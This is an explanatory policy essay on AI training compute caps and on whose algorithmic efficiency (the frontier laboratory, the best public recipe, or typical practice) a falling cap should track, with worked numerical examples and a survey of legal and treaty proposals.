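# Whose efficiency an AI training cap should track: the frontier laboratory or typical practice

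## Training compute caps and why rising efficiency weakens them

A training compute cap is a legal or agreed upper limit on the computation that anyone may use to train a single artificial intelligence (AI) model. Its supporters want to hold back the most capable and dangerous systems, and they limit computation because models have generally grown more capable as developers have used more of it in training. But as training methods improve, developers need less computation for the same result, so a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. Some proposals would lower the cap to compensate, but developers differ in efficiency, so whoever lowers it has to decide whose efficiency to track. The *reference* is the developer, training recipe or group of developers whose efficiency the cap tracks. It might be a frontier laboratory (a developer of the most capable models), the best recipe that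 anyone can assemble from published work, or the median developer.

### Counting training compute

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts repeatedly as it processes text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The adjustments take a great deal of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used in training, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its full rated speed.

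Nobody needs to count the operations one at a time. For most language models a good approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

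The formula describes pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then refine the model in what is called post-training. Heim and Koessler would leave post-training out of the count, partly because it usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining when they wrote. The recitals of the European Union's AI Act count post-training compute, along with the compute used to generate artificial training data.

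The choice of whose efficiency to track has come to matter more. A 2025 essay by Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI trends, with writers from Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of hard science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. The essay also discusses distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. If a regulator counts only the student's training, the owner of a strong older model will look much more efficient than a newcomer without one.

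### Caps and reporting thresholds

Most rules that mention training compute set a threshold rather than a cap. A developer who crosses the threshold may continue but takes on duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter to identify the few models that deserve a closer look. They warn against using compute alone to decide which safeguards a model ultimately needs, because compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

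Under a cap, compute alone determines whether a model may be trained. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt development of AI far beyond human ability. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but they think nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Their argument has force for a ban, which has to take effect before the dangerous model exists. But the exact level matters more for a cap than for a reporting threshold, because a threshold set too low creates paperwork for some harmless models, while a cap set at the same level forbids them.

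### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

A developer's algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which its methods reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability, compared with a fixed starting method. Suppose the starting method is the usual one when a cap takes effect, and it needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain capability. If a developer reaches the same capability two years later with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, its algorithmic efficiency is 4. If it then uses the full 10^24 FLOP, it gets a model that would have required 4 × 10^24 FLOP with the starting method. This larger figure is its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

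A regulator would have to divide the cap by 4 to bring the developer back to its original level of effective compute. The published number the regulator divides by is the efficiency index. A second developer whose efficiency had reached only 2 would then be limited to half the effective compute the cap originally allowed.

Scher and colleagues take the historical trend to be a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. At that pace, a cap fixed at 10^24 FLOP would after three years allow training that would have needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. A fixed cap still slows progress considerably. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, which, combined with threefold efficiency gains, makes effective compute grow about twelvefold a year. Under a fixed cap, only the threefold growth from efficiency remains. Finke (2026),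 in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore does not treat a compute limit as a pause in AI development, even when the limit is below the amounts developers commonly use.

Efficiency sometimes jumps by much more than the yearly average. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. After such a jump, a cap that falls on a fixed timetable would be too high until someone corrected it.

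There is a serious objection to writing any of this into law. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators not use effective compute for now, because the figure depends on the measure of performance, and researchers don't agree on which measure to use or when in a model's development to apply it. Checking a developer's figure may also require access to the developer's secrets. Their advice concerns regulators who would have to measure every model. An index for a whole industry needs fewer measurements, but somebody still has to choose the measure, and secrecy is just as much of a problem if the reference is a company that hides its methods.

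### Proposals for a falling cap

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave an early statement of the idea in a March 2023 essay for *Time* magazine. He called for a worldwide end to large training runs and a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. He said governments should then "move it downward over the coming years" to compensate for more efficient training. The passage also appeared in Data Center Dynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*. His essay gives no starting figure or rate of decline.

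Most proposals for international AI agreements rely on some kind of training compute threshold, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) would prohibit models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the prohibition, and a future agency would adjust it. Miotti expects the limit to come down, since dangerous systems "will require fewer computing resources over time". The draft defines "algorithmic improvement" to cover any reduction in the computation, data, time or cost required to develop advanced AI. It doesn't specify who must have achieved the reduction, so the definition includes both one company's secret method and a standard textbook technique.

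The MIRI draft also sets its cap at 10^24 FLOP, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Further training of models that predate the agreement has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose the 10^24 cap partly as a buffer against better algorithms, since it is a little below DeepSeek-V3's training compute. The buffer is thin, because if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the cap after about thirteen months.

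After that, the draft relies on people to lower the cap. A technical body proposes changes, and its Director-General can make an urgent one immediately, but that change lapses after thirty days unless an Executive Council approves it. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. So a lasting cut needs the consent of two governments whose own developers it would restrict.

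The technical body would track gains in training efficiency by testing the models developers declare to it, which would show what capabilities a given amount of training compute now produces. Results would vary, and the articles on thresholds and testing do not specify whether to lower the cap based on the best result or the typical one.

Scher and colleagues put more weight on preventing efficiency gains in the first place. Their draft restricts research that would sharply reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI, and it limits monitored training runs to an approved list of techniques. If this worked perfectly, efficiency would stop rising and the cap could stay fixed. They do not expect it to work perfectly, so they rely on tests of declared models to detect any remaining progress. The approved list could itself serve as a reference for the cap, because a regulator could measure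 how efficient a developer can be using only those techniques, but the draft does not propose this.

Finke considers the opposite change, asking when the signatories may safely raise the limit. The candidate conditions include expert agreement that the risks have fallen and the expiry of a fixed period. This is compatible with an efficiency index, which only keeps the permitted capability where it was, because permitting more capability is a separate decision. But if a regulator publishes a single number for the cap, outsiders will find it hard to tell the two kinds of change apart.

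### Thresholds in law and whose progress they follow

Laws now in force set thresholds for training compute but no general cap. Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It requires safety disclosures and incident reports, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order also set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order.

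Both laws provide for updates. The European systemic-risk category is meant for models at least as capable as "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", and lists algorithmic improvements as one reason to do so. California's Department of Technology must recommend, by January 2027 and each year after, whether to change the definition so that it covers foundation models at the frontier of AI development.

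This language points towards frontier laboratories as leaders in capability, not necessarily in efficiency. The most advanced model may come from a developer that spends the most and trains wastefully. "State of the art" is vaguer still, because it could mean the best technique known to anyone or the one that leading developers use. Heim and Koessler read the European definition as covering whichever models are at or above the frontier at any given time. On their reading, the compute threshold has to rise as long as leading developers keep enlarging their training runs, whereas a cap that aims to hold capability steady has to fall.

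They also see rising efficiency as a reason to raise a reporting threshold. As methods improve, smaller firms and universities can train models that only the richest companies could train before, so a low threshold burdens many developers and overloads the regulator. This argument is weaker for a cap, because a cap's supporters want to prevent a forbidden capability from spreading to more developers.

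Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models each type of threshold would cover. They projected the world's total AI compute at a median growth rate of 4.1-fold a year and divided the share used for training among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% interval |
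|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 in total by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| Fixed at 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 in total by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | – | 14–16 new models a year, 2025–2028 | 6–35 a year |

The first two forecasts are running totals and the third is a yearly count, so their sizes are not directly comparable. The number of new models crossing the fixed thresholds grows each year, while the yearly number near the largest run stays roughly level. Because the data cover only notable models, Kumar and Manning think their medians are more likely too low than too high.

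A threshold tied to the largest training run cannot serve as an efficiency index, although it appeals to officials with limited staff. It changes with how much compute the biggest spender uses, regardless of how efficiently anyone uses it. Under a cap it would also become circular, because the largest lawful run could never exceed the cap.

No legislator or drafter has specified in any of these laws and draft agreements whose efficiency a threshold adjustment should track. Miotti and the MIRI group say thresholds should respond to better algorithms, and the European legislators say something similar, but all of them leave later officials to decide whose algorithms to use as the reference.

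### Why efficiency would keep rising under a cap

The choice would matter less if a cap slowed the improvement of training methods. There is some reason to expect that it would, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models whose developers described their training in detail. It uses the original papers on those innovations to estimate the FLOP used in the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

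Many of the experiments were small. Those in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, a 25,000th of the cap in the MIRI draft. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation to develop. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some needed many chips for a short time. About half of the 36 could still have been developed under a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, or a limit of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

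The limits in this exercise are stricter than a training compute cap. Barnett imagines a budget for all the computing a researcher or company does in a given period, whereas a training cap applies to each model separately, so a developer can still run as many small experiments as it can afford.

The count relies on published papers, which leave out failed attempts and often the later, more expensive work of showing that a method holds up at scale. It also treats all innovations alike, so the half that a strict limit would have blocked might account for most of the gain in efficiency, or for very little of it. Among innovations that needed appreciable compute, the amount used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks caps at that level might begin to slow progress. However, researchers short of compute would economise, and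 might turn to methods that suit small training runs.

The catalogue excludes methods that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have kept secret, so it is weakest on the developers that a cap would constrain first. Still, the finding makes it unlikely that efficiency would stop rising once a cap stopped training runs from growing. Better methods would be the main legal way left to build a more capable model, so developers would have strong reason to work on them. To hold capability steady, a regulator would have to keep measuring efficiency and lowering the cap for as long as the cap lasted.

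## How the choice of reference changes the cap

Suppose a regulator wants to limit every model to a fixed amount of effective compute, *A*. The regulator measures the efficiency of the reference, *E*, and sets:

cap = A / E

A developer with efficiency *e* that uses the whole cap then reaches:

effective compute = (A / E) × e = A × e/E

A developer can exceed the target exactly when it is more efficient than the reference. A developer as efficient as the reference can at most reach the target, and a developer half as efficient can at most reach half of it. Developers without enough chips or money to use the whole cap will reach less.

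If all developers were equally efficient, *e* would always equal *E* and the regulator would not have to choose between them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start with a model that assumes equal efficiency, where developers differ only in how much they spend on compute, and later relax that assumption. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the assumption "clearly false", since some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others.

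### A worked example

This example uses a target of 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, which is within the range of real proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, lists four proposals with strict caps, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The efficiencies in the example are hypothetical: 30 for a leading laboratory, 10 for a developer using the best public recipe, 5 for the median developer and 2 for a laggard. This fifteenfold spread is plausible, since *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimated gaps of up to 61-fold between developers of smaller models.

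The table gives the effective compute each developer can reach under three caps, with the multiple of the target in brackets.

| Developer | Efficiency | Cap tracks the leader: 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | Cap tracks the best public recipe: 10^24 FLOP | Cap tracks the median: 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | 30 | 10^25 (1) | 3 × 10^25 (3) | 6 × 10^25 (6) |
| User of the best public recipe | 10 | 3.3 × 10^24 (1/3) | 10^25 (1) | 2 × 10^25 (2) |
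| Median developer | 5 | 1.7 × 10^24 (1/6) | 5 × 10^24 (1/2) | 10^25 (1) |
| Laggard | 2 | 6.7 × 10^23 (1/15) | 2 × 10^24 (1/5) | 4 × 10^24 (2/5) |

If the regulator tracked the laggard instead, the cap would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the leader could reach 15 times the target.

The leader gets 15 times as much effective compute as the laggard in every column. Changing the reference multiplies every developer's effective compute by the same factor, and no single cap can narrow this gap. At any one moment, changing the reference therefore has the same effect as changing the target. A cap of 2 × 10^24 FLOP follows from a target of 10^25 and the median developer, or from a target of 6 × 10^25 and the leading laboratory. Two governments could agree on the cap for different reasons and discover the disagreement only when they had to lower it.

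The choice of reference may also matter less than the starting figure. In this example, the choice of reference changes the cap by at most a factor of 15, while the strict caps in *How to Catch a GPU* differ by a factor of 1,000.

One way to judge how serious it is for the leader to reach six times the target is by how long the median developer would take to get there if the cap stayed at 2 × 10^24 FLOP. With efficiency tripling every year, that would take about 20 months. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training gains, is a tenfold improvement each year, which would shorten the wait to about nine months. The 80% interval for that guess is twofold to fiftyfold a year, so the wait could be anywhere from five and a half months to more than two and a half years.

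A strict reference also makes the cap harder to enforce. The MIRI draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and Scher and colleagues calculate that a 16-chip cluster would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. The same cluster would exceed the leader-based cap of 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP in about eight months. A regulator who based the cap on the leader would probably have to monitor smaller clusters.

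### Level and rate of change

In the table the efficiency index is a level, meaning the reference's efficiency compared with the starting method. A regulator could instead set the index to 1 on the day the cap takes effect and raise it only as the reference improves. If the initial cap is C₀, and the reference's efficiency has gone from E₀ to E since then, the rule becomes:

cap = C₀ × E₀/E

This is easier to administer, because nobody has to estimate how far apart developers were at the start, but it leaves those gaps in place. Suppose the initial cap is 10^25 FLOP, the median developer uses the starting method, with an efficiency of 1, and the leader's efficiency is 6. Everyone then improves fivefold, which brings the leader to 30 and the median developer to 5, as in the table. The index is now 5 whichever developer the regulator tracks, so the cap falls to 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The leader can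 still reach 6 × 10^25 effective FLOP, as it could on the first day. It will stay at six times the target as long as its efficiency and the reference's grow at the same rate.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) similarly argues that a tenfold compute gap between competing laboratories remains tenfold if a new technique helps both equally. With an index that starts at 1, the choice of reference affects later tightening only if the efficiency gap changes. The next table keeps the median developer's path the same, from 1 to 5, and varies the leader's starting point.

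| Leader's efficiency, start to now | Gap with the median developer | Cap if the index tracks the leader | Cap if the index tracks the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 30 | unchanged at 6 | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 to 30 | widened from 3 to 6 | 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 15 to 30 | narrowed from 15 to 6 | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |

In the last row, tracking the leader gives the looser cap because the leader only doubled its efficiency while the median developer improved fivefold. With an index of this kind, the strictest cap comes from tracking whichever reference improves fastest, and that may be a developer catching up from far behind.

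Small differences in efficiency growth compound. If the leader's efficiency rises fourfold a year and the median developer's threefold, then after five years a cap that tracks the leader will be about a quarter the size of one that tracks the median.

A regulator can correct the initial gap once, by dividing the first cap by the leader's efficiency at the start. If that efficiency is 6, the cap would begin at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25. The regulator could then follow the median developer's progress, and the leader would stay on target as long as both improved at the same pace. This requires one estimate of the leader's private efficiency, whereas a level index tied to the leader requires a new one at every revision.

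The evidence on whether efficiency gaps are widening is mixed. According to Pilz and colleagues, growing secrecy at leading laboratories is a reason to expect the gaps to widen. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Advances made in secret reach other developers only through leaks, independent discovery or researchers changing jobs. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with little compute catch up with the frontier, allows that hoarded innovations could slow them substantially, though they would still catch up in the long run if some progress remained shared.

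Developers with less compute can copy ideas and train on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that training on such outputs makes them several times more efficient relative to the leaders. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that between July 2024 and September 2026, the performance gap with the leading model fell by 53% for the tenth-ranked model and 66% for the fiftieth. However, these are gaps in capability, and they may have narrowed because the developers of lower-ranked models bought more compute, not because they became more efficient. A regulator could not safely assume that efficiency gaps will stay constant, or predict which way they will move.

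### When efficiency depends on scale

The formula uses one number for a developer's efficiency, whatever the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of language model. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one.

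A falling cap pushes developers towards smaller runs, where the same methods may be less efficient. Suppose a regulator measured the leader's efficiency as 30 on a run of 10^25 FLOP, and set the cap at 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP so that the leader would exactly reach the target. If the same methods achieved an efficiency of only 15 at the cap, the leader would reach half the target. To avoid this, a regulator would need to measure efficiency on runs about as large as the cap allows.

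The starting method can matter too if efficiency gains vary with scale. If they are the same at every scale, it cancels out of the ratio e/E and affects only the units. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large "mixture of experts" transformers, in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but stays at about 2 times that of ordinary transformers. An index based on the LSTM comparison would rise from 1 to 11.5 in five years, while one based on ordinary transformers would stay at 1.

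Most of that apparent growth comes from using more compute, which a cap would prevent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms only help developers who keep adding compute, so capabilities eventually stop rising if training runs stop growing. If reality were close to this, an index based on the years before the cap would tighten the cap far too quickly.

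The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used at most about 10^18 FLOP, though, and Epoch AI calls applying the results at 10^23 FLOP a heroic extrapolation. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved in a recent year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the likelier explanation. The formula A × e/E is still a reasonable guide when the developers' runs are similar in size, as they would be if all of them trained at the cap.

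### The most capable developer and the most efficient one

Suppose that, before any cap takes effect, one laboratory uses 10^26 FLOP with an efficiency of 10, and a smaller rival uses 10^25 FLOP with an efficiency of 30. The large laboratory has the better model, with effective compute of 10^27 against 3 × 10^26. A regulator might choose it as the reference because it is the frontier laboratory, and set a cap of 10^24 FLOP to hold effective compute at 10^25. Under that cap, the large laboratory would reach 10^25, but its rival would reach 3 × 10^25 and become the leader.

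Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first among the developers that invest most in compute. That is plausible while spending is unlimited, but a cap that binds all the main developers removes the advantage of spending more on a single run. The most efficient developer could then be the first to reach a dangerous capability, even if it had never produced the best model.

Mertens and colleagues analysed 809 language models and attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the highest score in the data but was relatively inefficient for an OpenAI model. They also found that one company can train two models whose efficiency differs more than fortyfold. A regulator that uses a company as the reference therefore also has to specify whether to measure the company's most efficient model, its most capable model or something in between.

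### Bounding the most dangerous model or the average one

The purpose of the cap determines whether it is a failure for the leader to reach six times the target. If the purpose is to prevent anyone from training a model above a certain level, the reference has to be the most efficient developer anywhere, even one working in secret. With any less efficient reference, at least one developer can lawfully exceed the target.

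Scher and colleagues have this purpose in mind when they write that a breakout to superintelligence "by anyone, anywhere, cannot be allowed to happen even once". *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) applies the same standard to a wider class of models, including those that could help build a more dangerous successor, and argues that governments must lower the threshold if anyone can train such a model below it. The standard is this strict because letting someone train such a model would be almost impossible to undo. A model that took 10,000 or more chips to train may run on a few, and no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

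This approach restricts every other developer more than the target requires. In the worked example, the cap holds the median developer to a sixth of the permitted capability and the laggard to a fifteenth, even though neither could have trained a model above the target under a cap several times higher.

A regulator might care more about harms that accumulate across many models and users, such as routine fraud or accidents. Heim and Koessler observe that risks from accidents, and to some extent misuse, rise with the number of users. They also argue that a threshold needs to fall no faster than efficiency grows, and perhaps more slowly, because society may learn to cope with a given capability. Such a regulator could accept a few models above the target and choose a reference closer to typical practice. The case for doing so is much weaker when the concern is a catastrophe that leaves society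 no chance to learn.

To track typical practice, the regulator must choose which average to use. Tracking the median ensures that at least half of developers cannot exceed the target, but it doesn't limit how far the others can exceed it. To hold mean effective compute at the target, the regulator would have to divide by mean efficiency, which one highly efficient developer can raise. With nine developers at an efficiency of 5 and one at 30, the median is 5 and the mean is 7.5. Tracking the mean instead of the median would lower the cap from 2 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP and reduce the leader's maximum effective compute from six times the target to four times. Weighting developers by their compute could change the cap again.

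In the MIRI draft, the cap's level does not fit its purpose. The purpose requires a limit on the most efficient developer, but Scher and colleagues set the level with DeepSeek-V3 in mind, a model with published methods. A developer 3.3 times as efficient as DeepSeek was then could lawfully match that model on the first day of the agreement, before anyone's methods had improved.

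## Tracking the best public training recipe

The best public recipe includes the network's design, the training algorithm, the settings for both, and the training text. A regulator could measure the recipe's efficiency without access to trade secrets. A public agency would download the methods and data, train models itself, and publish the results for others to check.

### Measuring efficiency by retraining dated recipes

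There is a precedent in image recognition. Hernandez and Brown retrained published models in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous 2012 model, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, a result that Gundlach and colleagues cite. That is about 1.7-fold a year. An agency could do something similar for language models:

1. Fix a test, and keep it the same for every recipe.
2. Choose published recipes from different years, including one that was usual when the cap took effect.
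3. Train models with each recipe at several levels of compute. At each level, try several model sizes, because a developer can use the same FLOP on a larger model or on more text.
4. Plot test scores against compute and fit a curve for each recipe.
5. Choose a score and read off how much compute each recipe needs to reach it.

Dividing the compute the starting recipe needs by the compute a later one needs gives the later recipe's efficiency.

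The test should consist of tasks or questions. Pretraining loss, which researchers often use to compare training methods, measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. It depends on which text the model has to predict, so it is a poor way to compare recipes that use different datasets.

Patel and Han (2026), in the Dwarkesh Podcast article *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, followed this procedure on a small scale. They took seven public model recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, and seven public datasets from the same years. The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, is far larger and more carefully filtered. They trained models at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.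 The largest run would take one A100 chip about nine hours at its full rated speed.

At 10^19 FLOP, Patel and Han found that better data had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 since 2019, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying the two gives about 44, or 1.9-fold a year. But when they compared the 2025 recipe and data together directly with those of 2019, the combined gain was only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. An efficiency index of 44 would cut a cap of 10^25 FLOP to 2.3 × 10^23, while an index of 15 would cut it to 6.7 × 10^23.

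Gundlach and colleagues found a similar discrepancy when they tested improvements to network design and training. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, an older type of language model, but the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement. An agency therefore has to train a model with the complete recipe. If it combined the savings reported in separate papers instead, it would probably set the cap too low.

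Patel and Han report that the effects of data and model recipes are mostly independent. Simply adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. However, the same gain in score doesn't always correspond to the same proportional saving in compute.

The choice of test also affects the result. The Pile, a public dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse in the experiment than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because their benchmarks mostly use ordinary English prose, which makes much of what a model learns from the Pile unhelpful. An agency that tested coding might rank the same datasets differently, and its cap would then track progress in coding.

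Old recipes also need to be tuned as carefully as new ones. Results depend heavily on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Patel and Han tuned it but could not tune everything, and they expect the true uncertainty in the model-recipe gains to be larger than their error bars. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of SGD, an older training procedure that researchers long thought was much worse than its successor, Adam, for training transformers. A later study found that the gap was very small with the right settings. If an agency tunes the new recipe well and the old one badly, it will overestimate progress and tighten the cap too much.

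### Whether a gain at 10^19 FLOP holds at 10^25

A cap of 10^25 FLOP is a million times the compute used by the largest run in Patel and Han's experiment. A single run at the cap would occupy 10,000 A100s for more than five weeks, even at full rated speed. An agency could hardly repeat such a run for every recipe and model size, so it would have to extrapolate from smaller runs.

Gundlach and colleagues' work shows how badly this can go wrong. They began with ablations, removing or replacing one component of a training method at a time to measure how much compute it saved. Most of the components saved less than a factor of two. Their scaling experiments used models with up to 29 million parameters. A modern transformer and one without several improvements made since 2017 got better with extra compute at nearly the same rate, so the modern version's advantage stayed about constant. Only the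 transformer's lead over the LSTM, described earlier, grew with compute.

They identify a second gain that grows with scale. Developers once followed a rule that put too much extra compute into larger models and too little into more text. Researchers at DeepMind corrected the rule in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. The old rule had wasted little compute in small runs but wasted much more in large ones.

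Gundlach and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, that efficiency rose 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and changes that help equally at every scale only 2.6. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may be as little as 20-fold. An agency that ran its tests at that scale could therefore have underestimated the gain in large runs by a factor of more than 150.

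The larger figure is very uncertain, because small changes in the fitted curves make a large difference over such distances. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses that figure.

The benefits of newer techniques do not all change with scale in the same direction. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models. One estimated a sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP and the other a twentyfold saving at 10^20 FLOP. Their estimates differ, but in both studies the saving grows with compute. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested a small language model at two sizes. Techniques that they expected to help mainly in large runs made the smaller model worse and only matched the baseline in the larger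 one. An agency relying on small runs might reject the techniques that matter most at the cap.

Data filtering, by contrast, may help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han suggest that a small model needs carefully chosen text because it has little room to store what it learns, whereas a large one can tolerate more low-quality text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same text many times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank with scale, until it was best not to filter at all.

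The gain from better data also seems unlikely to disappear soon after 10^19 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues describe a comparison of datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which the researchers reported a tenfold efficiency gain for their own new dataset. Most of the older web datasets in that comparison were within a factor of three of one another. However, the largest training runs in the comparison were still a factor of 1,000 below 10^25 FLOP.

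The 15-fold gain that Patel and Han measured could be too high or too low for large runs. An index of 15 would make the cap three times too strict if the true gain at the cap were 5, and three times too loose if it were 45. An agency could reduce this uncertainty with larger tests. A run of 10^23 FLOP would take 100 A100s about five weeks at full rated speed, and a government could afford such runs for a few leading recipes.

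### How often to measure

When gains depend on scale, the interval between measurements also matters. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers whether AI systems that do AI research could improve themselves very quickly without more computing hardware. His argument applies to a cap because training runs stop growing in both cases.

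He illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Suppose a new technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP. If researchers discover it while runs are small but measure its benefit only after runs are much larger, they will record a fourfold gain. Most of that gain came from the growth in compute, which a cap would have prevented.

Measuring more often makes the error smaller. In another of Davidson's examples, a company uses 10^25 FLOP for its best model in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the efficiency gain appears to be a little over 3. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company could train a model with its 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5. The two results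 are close because compute only tripled between measurements. Davidson thinks companies probably measure every few months, which would keep the inflation small.

An agency could estimate efficiency gains by comparing each year's best public recipe with the previous year's, using runs as close as possible to the size of the current cap. This would give a better estimate than comparing today's recipe with a very old one. Forethought argues that if most past gains depended on larger runs, there is less reason to expect the threefold yearly fall in required compute that Scher and colleagues took as their trend, and a fixed cap would stay effective for longer.

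### Estimating progress from released models

An agency could also estimate efficiency without training any models itself. It would collect the release date, test scores and estimated training compute of existing models, and calculate how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score had fallen.

The best-known estimate of this kind is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who fitted a statistical model to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli, they found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Most people round this to a threefold reduction each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still bases its range of two- to sixfold a year on the same study.

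The estimate is widely used but uncertain. Epoch AI's recalculated interval is 1.5- to 64-fold a year. The statistical model assumes that all developers were equally efficient at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

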